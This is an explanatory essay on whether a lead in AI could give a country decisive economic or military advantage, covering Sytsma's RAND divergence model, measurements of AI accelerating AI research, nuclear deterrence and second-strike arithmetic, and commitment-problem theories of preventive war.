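Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND report, models the dispute mathematically. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead in developing or using AI reinforces itself and the income gap grows until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. The term describes a capacity for dominance, whether or not the leader intends to use it. Sytsma stresses that such an advantage does not amount to military or political control.

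His model tracks the gaps between two blocs, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive their technology makes each unit of work. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much of their economy's work they give to AI. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in their capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy. The model also includes gaps in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines (Δκ), and in income (Δy). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a leader-to-follower ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about 100 times as much.

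At first the leader enjoys a head start that pushes up its technology, deployment and hardware. Once the head start has faded and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year according to these rules:

- change in the technology gap = λxΔx + βΔz
- change in the deployment gap = λzΔz + ρΔx
- change in the hardware gap = λhΔh + μΔy

The λ terms measure how each gap would change without the influence of the others. A negative value means that the gap shrinks, for instance because the follower copies the leader. At λx = −0.14, half of the technology gap would disappear in five years. The other terms measure how the gaps affect one another. Large-scale use of AI generates experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

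The income gap is Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz), where Δκ is the capital gap. If investors respond quickly, capital adjusts at once and the income gap equals Δx + Δz. If they respond slowly, the capital gap moves 7% to 12% of the way towards the income gap each year. Slow investment delays the growth of an income gap, but it cannot turn divergence into convergence when hardware is plentiful.

A short derivation shows when the lead grows. For a given technology gap, the deployment gap settles where the push from better technology matches its natural decline, at Δz = ρΔx/|λz|. Deployment on that scale adds βρΔx/|λz| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx|Δx. The gap grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which rearranges to

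βρ > λxλz

where λx and λz are both negative, so that their product is positive. If λx is itself positive, the technology gap feeds on itself and grows whatever β and ρ are. Sytsma refers to this case as an intelligence explosion.

Two of the report's illustrative cases show that whether a lead grows or fades can depend heavily on the inputs. In the "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The lead grows because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is far above 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, even though technology spreads to the follower quite fast. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much with size, and the lead fades because 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is well below 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

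Scarce hardware changes the loop. The leader cannot use AI more widely just because its AI has improved. It must first earn more, then build data centres, then learn from running AI in them. With fast investment, and as long as λh + μ is negative, the lead now grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

so ρ no longer matters and μ takes its place. The report's "stable gap" case shows the difference most clearly.

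| Case | Plentiful hardware: βρ and λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ and λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, lead grows | 0.09 > 0.02, lead grows |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, lead fades | 0.0005 < 0.06, lead fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, lead grows | 0.01 < 0.015, lead fades |

Scarce hardware also slows the growth of the lead. With plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gaps in that case eventually double about once a year, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold. With scarce hardware, doubling takes about four and a half years. A chip shortage therefore gives the follower time, and in some cases it reverses the outcome. But it can also protect the leader, because a poorer follower cannot afford to build enough capacity to overcome the shortage. If chips were scarce, the American advantage in producing them would matter more than a lead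 of a few months in models.

The flywheel needs very strong effects. With β at 0.9, a leader that used AI 2.7 times as intensively as its rival would multiply its relative advantage in technology by about 2.5 every year from that experience alone. Sytsma offers no evidence for a value that high and says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent. The case shows that a lead can become decisive without self-improving AI, but it doesn't establish whether any real industry learns that fast from use.

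### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. In each of the eight combinations, 20% to 24% of runs converged, and 39% to 62% reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, a threshold the report calls "DEA-100". In the remaining runs, the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, a small gap to call "decisive".

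A 100-fold income gap is extreme. A leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend in one year what the follower earned in ten. To open that gap in 20 years from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than its rival. Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) compared a modelled economy in which autonomous AI can replace workers with one in which AI only assists them. The first grew 3.8 points a year faster on average. Its growth advantage reached 25 points by 2045 only when AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce.

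A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one. The length of the head start hardly affected how many runs converged, because in the equations the initial lead influences how soon a gap becomes large, but the feedback terms alone determine whether it grows. For a government assessing its prospects, the length of a rival's lead therefore matters less than these feedbacks.

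Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and those runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Nearly all of the other 82 runs that did so relied on scarce hardware and reinvested income. Only two resulted from the flywheel alone, because a bloc that keeps expanding its use of AI usually runs short of hardware before the gap becomes extreme.

These percentages are shares of the assumptions Sytsma chose to sample, not probabilities that a country will come to dominate. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs started with a positive λx, meaning that technology was self-reinforcing. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs in which λx was negative. The 5% is more relevant to a reader who is confident that rivals will keep copying each other, and the 78% to one who expects a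 strong intelligence explosion.

The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma drew both evenly from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while λxλz is at most 0.108 when λx is negative. Most draws therefore meet the condition for a growing lead if hardware is plentiful, even without self-reinforcing technology.

Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 for λx on the recent rate of improvement in AI software, which is equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms. He assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of it matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lasting difference between the blocs. The extra speed is three times the current rate, so the limit is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down. If rivals copied more and only a tenth of the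 extra speed remained, the limit would be 0.21, and about 41% of draws would be positive instead of 62%.

The calculation also infers a positive λx from faster research, which is open to question. A positive λx means that the gap widens in proportion to its own size, so a leader twice as far ahead pulls away twice as fast. A single jump in research speed would widen the gap by some amount each year, but not in proportion to its size. Proportional growth would require AI to keep accelerating research as it improved.

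Other assumptions affect the results in ways that are harder to measure. Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, that it stays under its operators' control, that the strength of each feedback is fixed for 20 years, and that no alliances form against the leader. He notes that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit.

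### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve if it waited to act. He took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, returned to the moment when the leader was five times as rich as the follower, and changed the parameters from then on. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it limits the spread of the leader's AI to other markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

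| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In runs where technological progress sped up further progress, even strong denial usually only delayed the outcome, by a little over a year on average. When the follower acted much earlier, strong denial prevented the outcome in about a quarter of these runs. Without that feedback, it nearly always succeeded, though there were only about 80 such runs. In those runs, hardware and income drive divergence, and the policy restricts both.

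Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this most strongly when technology is self-reinforcing. In the other runs, strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial with the same timing, and it worked about as well at somewhat larger gaps as at smaller ones.

The simulations also leave out how a follower would carry out its policy. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would have to cut that rival off from chips and building materials, and it might lack the means. Export controls work today because the countries that impose them own the technology. Middle powers that hold an essential part of the supply chain could perhaps still restrict a rival's access, as the Netherlands can with chipmaking machines. The model doesn't cover other things a desperate follower might try, including sabotage.

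### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Much therefore depends on whether λx is positive, and nobody has measured it. Researchers have begun to measure a related effect, how much better AI speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this effect must be for progress to accelerate without more researchers or compute.

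Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, it improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Each improvement uses up an easy idea, which tends to slow later research, but it also makes AI more capable, which can speed research up. Acceleration sustains itself if, with both effects included, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of further gains by more than 1%.

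A modest increase in how much AI helps researchers can be enough to make progress accelerate by itself. In an invented example, a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the pace of research by 0.6%. It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the pace by 0.5%. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is below 1, so progress gradually slows. If AI became more useful to researchers, and each 1% gain in capability raised the pace by 0.9% instead, the total would be 1.05 and progress would accelerate by itself.

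Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that the threshold is 15%, meaning that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Judging by how much engineers say AI helps them, the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over eight points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a 9% gain per point doubles research productivity, while 15% would triple it. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough and see ample evidence that the effect has been getting stronger.

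The group warns that an acceleration that sustains itself for a time could still weaken. AI may write code quickly but lack the judgement to choose good experiments, in which case human researchers would limit the pace of progress. Experiments also need compute, and the supply of chips, power and money may not keep up.

In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests, Anthropic judged the model "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The company's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for any sustained period.

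Six weeks later came a more detailed study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI, though human researchers still directed the work.

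The two assessments are more compatible than they seem. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, and AI accounts for most of the increase, then AI alone raised it to between about 1.5 and 1.9 times that level. This is a large effect, but short of the doubling Anthropic had looked for. METR also used later data, and AI's contribution was growing.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. People often misjudge their own productivity, and the model was too new to have affected most of the year's progress. The gap between 12 and 1.9 could also arise because experiments, compute or human decisions still slow the work. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress,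 but it did not establish that the acceleration could sustain itself.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Cunningham also works at METR, so his group's estimate and the study of Anthropic do not come from wholly separate researchers.

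The reason for the redactions bears on the dispute between Davidson and Kokotajlo. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The models behind the latest gains were also unreleased, so rivals could not distill them. Anthropic was thus already limiting the spread of its methods without a government forcing it to, which is part of what Davidson thought a leader would need to do. Its American rivals may still be making similar discoveries independently.

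A lag of constant length now leaves a follower further behind. If all American developers had accelerated as much as Anthropic, China's lag of six and a half months would equal about a year of progress at the earlier pace. Davidson's argument relies on the same mechanism at a larger scale, but the gap widens only if the follower does not speed up as well. A Chinese company that uses AI to accelerate its own research, or copies the results of American research, reduces λx. METR studied only one company, so it could not assess whether followers are speeding up in these ways.

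Faster AI research also does not automatically make a country richer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding better training methods, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI could improve quickly at the narrow capabilities and slowly at the broad ones. METR's result, as Chan and Huamani describe it, concerns "well specified tasks", which are closer to the narrow kind. Much of the work in a factory, hospital or ministry is not so clearly specified, and a leading country would have to automate a great deal of it before its lead in research became a lead in income.

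## Could superior AI overturn the military balance?

A lead in AI research could matter to armed forces before it made a country much richer. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence could have as decisive a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

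Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and that they could produce a century's worth of military technology in less than ten years. He compares this to going through the twentieth century at high speed, with an army moving from horses and rifles to tanks within a couple of years, and to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

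Aschenbrenner uses Iraq to show what falling behind in technology could mean. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. The war killed 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner attributes this result to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and tank sights.

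The comparison supports his claim about a lead of two or three years better than his claim about months. At a century of progress per decade, a two-year lead equals 20 years of progress, but a three-month lead equals only two and a half. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if progress were many times faster still. The coalition had also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before its ground attack, and Iraq, unlike China and Russia, could not hit back at American cities.

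### Where a military advantage could come from

Faster research could upset defence planning even without a war. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By the time the US Navy deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, detection science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life.

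Nobody knows whether AI will speed up science that much. The OpenAI group found very few measurements, and the views it cites differ widely. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials research into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by helping researchers make good predictions from a wrong theory, which they might then keep for longer.

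A new design also has to become a working weapon, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm requires factories, production lines and trained units, and each involves thousands of decisions that people and organisations disagree about. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove much of this delay. Without such factories, a country could design weapons much faster than it could build them.

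In some kinds of combat, numbers may matter more than quality. A RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), recommends that American forces look for ways to combine AI with mass. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, in the report's model 950 simple drones defeat a smaller number of better ones.

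The best-known model of this kind is the "square law" that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In this model, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A side with three times as many drones wins unless each enemy drone is more than nine times as effective. The law assumes that every drone can attack every enemy drone, which may not hold for a very large swarm.

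If the law is roughly right, better AI in each weapon is a weak substitute for industrial capacity, and that could help China. Aschenbrenner himself notes that China built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he worries that China could outbuild the United States. An American lead in AI would be worth more if it also raised production, the economic route discussed earlier.

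Commanders could use AI to see more of the battlefield and decide faster. Military planners have been too optimistic about this before. War on the Rocks quotes a 1990s forecast that, by 2025, it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that misdirection technologies were outperforming detection technologies. Burdette's report recommends using AI for deception.

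Even a superintelligent opponent could not predict everything. Fearon imagines a general who chooses between several lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. The opponent's AI cannot know the result before the order goes out, because it has no information about the toss.

AI could also expose secrets without theft. Pruet and colleagues point out that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before outside researchers described it openly. A capable AI might work out the physics behind a secret weapon in the same way. This could hurt the leading country as well as help it, because a country with a slightly older model might rediscover what the leader was hiding. But if most research took place inside a data centre, foreign governments would have few signs that a breakthrough was coming.

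### What researchers have measured

Cyber operations are one of the possible sources of advantage with the best test evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's network tests, described earlier, suggest that AI can do long stretches of skilled attack work at low cost.

A military command system is a much harder target than those simulated networks, which nobody was actively defending. A nuclear-armed state is likely to give its command networks some of its best protection. It can run several systems on different software and disconnect the most important ones from outside networks. An attacker cannot test its tools on the real target, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a copy, and secrecy would limit how accurate the copy was.

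The effects of a cyberattack may also be temporary. To gain anything lasting, the attacker would need to follow up with force before the defender repaired its systems. Fearon suggests that if both sides became much better at hacking, war might become slightly less likely, since neither could be confident that its own forces would work as planned. He worries more about a one-sided advantage, where one country could find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling its opponent's. That country could fight far more effectively, at least for a time, but he does not know whether such an advantage is realistic.

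There is also evidence that AI can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the institute and Oxford, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Persuading a general to surrender would still be much harder than persuading someone to make a donation, which carries little risk. An officer who disobeys orders risks prison and has colleagues arguing the other way. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade a huge majority of people of whatever view its owner wanted. He expects more distrust and division. This could still give an adversary a strategic advantage, because a government that its citizens do not trust will find it harder to mobilise them in a crisis.

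### How nuclear weapons protect weaker states

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike, which makes attacking it first suicidal. Before nuclear weapons, a country generally had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the richer and better-armed side had a large advantage. With a secure second strike, a state can threaten its opponent's cities even while losing on the battlefield.

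North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons can give. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the case in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but they have little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about, and its safety from invasion does not depend on American goodwill.

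Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, whereas earlier wars were more like wrestling matches. In a wrestling match, the stronger side can win even if it cares less. In a nuclear crisis, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state with more at stake can prevail. A country that used AI only to grow richer or improve its army could therefore still have to back down against a nuclear power with more at stake.

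Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove the limit. He expects better sensors to locate even today's quietest submarines, and tiny drones to sabotage weapons on the ground. Robot factories could also build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Lalwani says an attacker could weaken a second strike by destroying the weapons before launch, preventing the order to launch, or shooting the missiles down.

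**Finding and destroying the weapons.** Submarines are usually the hardest to find. Radar is of little use under water, the ocean is vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. It could also search satellite images for the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. The defender can respond with decoys, false sounds or netting over roads. Some of these measures are cheap, and a country does not need AI as good as its rival's to use them.

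A breakthrough in detecting submarines would matter more to some countries than to others. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so an opponent that could track those submarines would threaten its entire deterrent. Russia and China would still have mobile launchers and other weapons on land.

**Preventing the order to launch.** AI-assisted hacking could disrupt warning systems or delay orders, but the United States alone has more than 150 systems for nuclear command and communication, and some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Retaliation may also not need a new order. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell their commanders to retaliate. The commanders open it if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country.

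**Missile defence.** A defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and destroy missiles flying between Russia and the United States at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help distinguish real warheads from decoys, but its developers would need reliable data about decoys, which the other side has good reason to hide. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. States can also avoid missile defences by using other weapons, such as Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

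### How many warheads would get through?

The estimated number of warheads that would reach their targets is the size of the arsenal multiplied by the share that survives the first strike and the share of those that gets past the defences. The arsenals and percentages below are invented.

| Defender's warheads | Destroyed before launch | Share of the rest intercepted | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
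| 200 | 95% | 90% | 1 |
| 200 | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| 200 | 95% | 10% | 9 |
| 400 | 95% | 90% | 2 |

At 95% and 90%, the attacker would expect one warhead to arrive. At 80% and 50%, which would still be a remarkable military achievement, it would expect twenty. If the defender doubled its arsenal, twice as many would arrive unless the attacker improved too.

Even the first row is less favourable to an attacker than it looks, because the one warhead that gets through is an average. If each warhead independently had a 0.5% chance of getting through, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of the 200 did. To be 99% sure of stopping them all, the attacker would have to cut the chance for each warhead to about 1 in 20,000.

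Decoys can greatly weaken a missile defence. Suppose that ten warheads survive a first strike and the attacker has 20 interceptors that never miss, enough to stop all ten. If the country it attacked launches the warheads among 90 decoys that look exactly the same, the interceptors will hit 20 of the 100 objects. On average, they will stop two warheads and the other eight will arrive.

An attacker would not know which row of the table described its situation. Suppose its advisers see a 90% chance that the first row is correct and a 10% chance that the defender has fooled their sensors and the second row is correct. The average is then only about three warheads, but there is a one-in-ten chance of twenty nuclear explosions, perhaps on as many cities. A leader who considered even one explosion too many would already have a strong reason not to attack.

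The advisers could not remove this doubt by testing either, because they could test a single interceptor or sensor but not a simultaneous attack on every submarine, launcher and silo of a real opponent. Fearon argues that AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic rehearsal. This uncertainty helps the defender, which does not need to make its weapons impossible to find as long as the attacker is unsure that it has found them all.

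The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that some of the necessary calculations may be impossible in practice for any computer. Winter-Levy agrees that the problem is extremely hard but does not go that far.

Nuclear experts disagree about how much an imperfect first strike would be worth. Many academics believe that if 20 of an opponent's 200 warheads survived, the retaliation would be such a disaster that destroying the other 180 would bring no meaningful victory. The US government has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could strengthen a country's threats without making a perfect first strike possible, as long as the opponent believed that the country might really escalate.

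### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

The most detailed recent argument that deterrence could fail is about cost. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that first strikes have been impractical because finding and destroying every weapon was too expensive. Missile defence has a similar problem if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, because the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the country with the better AI could afford to keep building interceptors.

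Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would only bring the interceptor in his example down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. His case favourable to interception needs a hundredfold reduction. Even then, the side with the missiles could add decoys, which are often much cheaper than missiles.

Pimpale's evidence on costs also suggests a smaller initial saving. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI made that work free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. He expects further savings because the remaining costs include engineers' work and components whose prices mainly reflect research and testing. That is plausible, but he does not show that total costs would fall by a factor of ten, let alone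 a hundred.

The argument is stronger if the follower cannot reduce its own costs. A country that responded by building more silos and submarines might spend more on each one than its rival spent on countering it. According to Pimpale, the follower's other options are to seek arms control or to interfere with the leader's AI before the gap becomes too large. He doubts that the leader would accept a treaty that benefited only its rival.

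Pimpale also thinks more accurate weapons could weaken moral objections to a first strike. An attacker that could hit silos precisely would need much smaller nuclear explosions, and he estimates deaths might fall from millions to tens of thousands. But this estimate assumes the strike succeeds. If 20 of the defender's warheads survived, retaliation could kill far more people in the attacker's own country.

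Scholars have warned about the end of nuclear deterrence before. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars argued in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. No nuclear power has tried to disarm another since then, but the scholars may still have been right about the technology, since a government may have the means for a first strike and not want to use it.

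### What if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt?

Most of the defender's countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy therefore compares how fast an AI lead turns into military capability with how fast threatened states adapt. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, a rival might not have time to build decoys, move its missiles or redesign its command system. Both he and Lalwani say such rapid progress could change their conclusions.

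A secret advance is more likely to improve the destruction of weapons before launch than the interception of missiles. If the United States used better AI to analyse satellite images that it already had, China might not notice. If it filled the oceans with sensors or built tens of thousands of interceptors, China would see the work and could respond. In the third row of the table, which represents a secret advance, the attacker destroys 95% of the warheads before launch but intercepts only 10% of the rest, and nine arrive.

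The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s is a partial precedent. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the Navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking them. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one attack, because it would also have had to find all the other weapons.

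Political leaders may also be slower to act than the technology allows. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. A leader might accept the risk if defeat in the AI race seemed certain to be catastrophic. Winter-Levy thinks this is unlikely, because leaders know what a nuclear war looks like and are much less sure what losing an AI race would mean.

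Even a small loss of confidence in second-strike weapons could be dangerous. A government that feared for its command system might let lower-ranking officers launch missiles, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack. It might also order its mobile launchers to drive faster. Each measure makes retaliation more certain but accidents more likely.

France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons (Horowitz, 2026). However, nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions for this principle or means of enforcing it, according to the Arms Control Association's article *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026).

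None of these protections covers a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, whose position is closer to Iraq's in 1991. Fearon accepts that the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield could take territory from non-nuclear opponents, much as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. They might also take places that a nuclear power did not consider vital.

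He guesses that AI will nevertheless favour defenders in conventional war once more than one state has it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit. If he is right, the danger to a non-nuclear country is greatest while its opponent has the technology and it does not.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The American nuclear monopoly is the one real case of a country alone possessing a revolutionary weapon. The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For those four years, no other country could retaliate in kind. If sole possession of a superior weapon were enough for control, the United States should have been able to impose its terms on the Soviet Union.

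It obtained much less than that. In 1946, Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The monopoly also didn't prevent the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, which might have seemed its most important use.

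The US nuclear monopoly may have helped to contain Soviet power. The United States and its allies supplied West Berlin by air for almost a year, and Soviet forces did not shoot the planes down. The Soviet army also did not attack Western Europe, where it had a large advantage on land. Historians cannot show how much of this restraint was due to the bomb, because Stalin had other reasons to avoid another major war so soon after World War II.

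American weakness explains part of this record. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and a war would have exposed Western Europe to a Soviet invasion. American leaders also chose not to use the advantage they had. According to Winter-Levy, they did not believe the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

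The comparison between the American nuclear monopoly and superintelligence is imperfect in ways that favour Aschenbrenner's argument. American factories produced bombs slowly, whereas he expects AI to design and build new weapons at great speed. He also imagines an attacker that could disarm its rival without suffering many casualties, which President Truman could not do. The monopoly is still evidence against assuming that a country with a temporary lead will turn it into lasting control, though it does not refute his claim about what superintelligence could do. Overwhelming technological superiority also did not bring the United States political victory in Vietnam or against the Taliban.

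The Soviet Union was unwilling to rely on American restraint. After Hiroshima, Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet atomic programme, and his scientists worked partly from American designs that spies had stolen. Their first bomb was a close copy of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

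## What would rivals do before a lead became decisive?

Stalin had four years to match the American bomb. But a government that expected a rival's AI to become overwhelming within months might doubt that it could catch up in time, and might consider stopping the rival by force. Even a government that was neither aggressive nor mistaken could reach that point, because the side growing stronger may have no way to bind itself to keep its promises later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

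### Why the stronger side's promises may fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes don't. One of his answers is that states know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and may gain by exaggerating or hiding them. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when each side understands the other perfectly.

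Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, such as the revenue from a shipping route, and one of them, the follower, is about to fall behind in AI. If the follower fights now, it has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and the war costs each side 1, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to one in ten. A war over the remaining nine years would then be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1, so the follower would not fight and the leader would not need to concede anything. Peace therefore gives the follower at most the whole prize in the first year, worth 1, and it attacks because fighting now is worth 4.

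A binding promise to share the prize equally would give each side 5, more than the 4 each expects from war. The leader might sincerely offer to share, but both governments already know that a year later it could keep everything at no risk.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an invasion later. The follower in the example would depend on the leader's goodwill for nine years.

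The speed of the change matters a great deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can explain several kinds of war, including preventive wars and wars over territory that would make its new owner stronger. Suppose the follower's chance of winning falls by only four percentage points a year, from 50% in the first year to 14% in the tenth. The leader can now keep the peace by conceding 86% of the prize in the first year, 78% in the second and a little less each year after that. From the eighth year it concedes nothing, because the follower would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. No war breaks out, but the follower ends up with only the leader's goodwill to protect it.

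The follower would also have no reason to attack if its losses from war were large enough. If those losses were more than 4 instead of 1, one year of the prize would be better than war. Attacking a nuclear-armed leader could cause far greater losses than that.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the European great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once its army had grown. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

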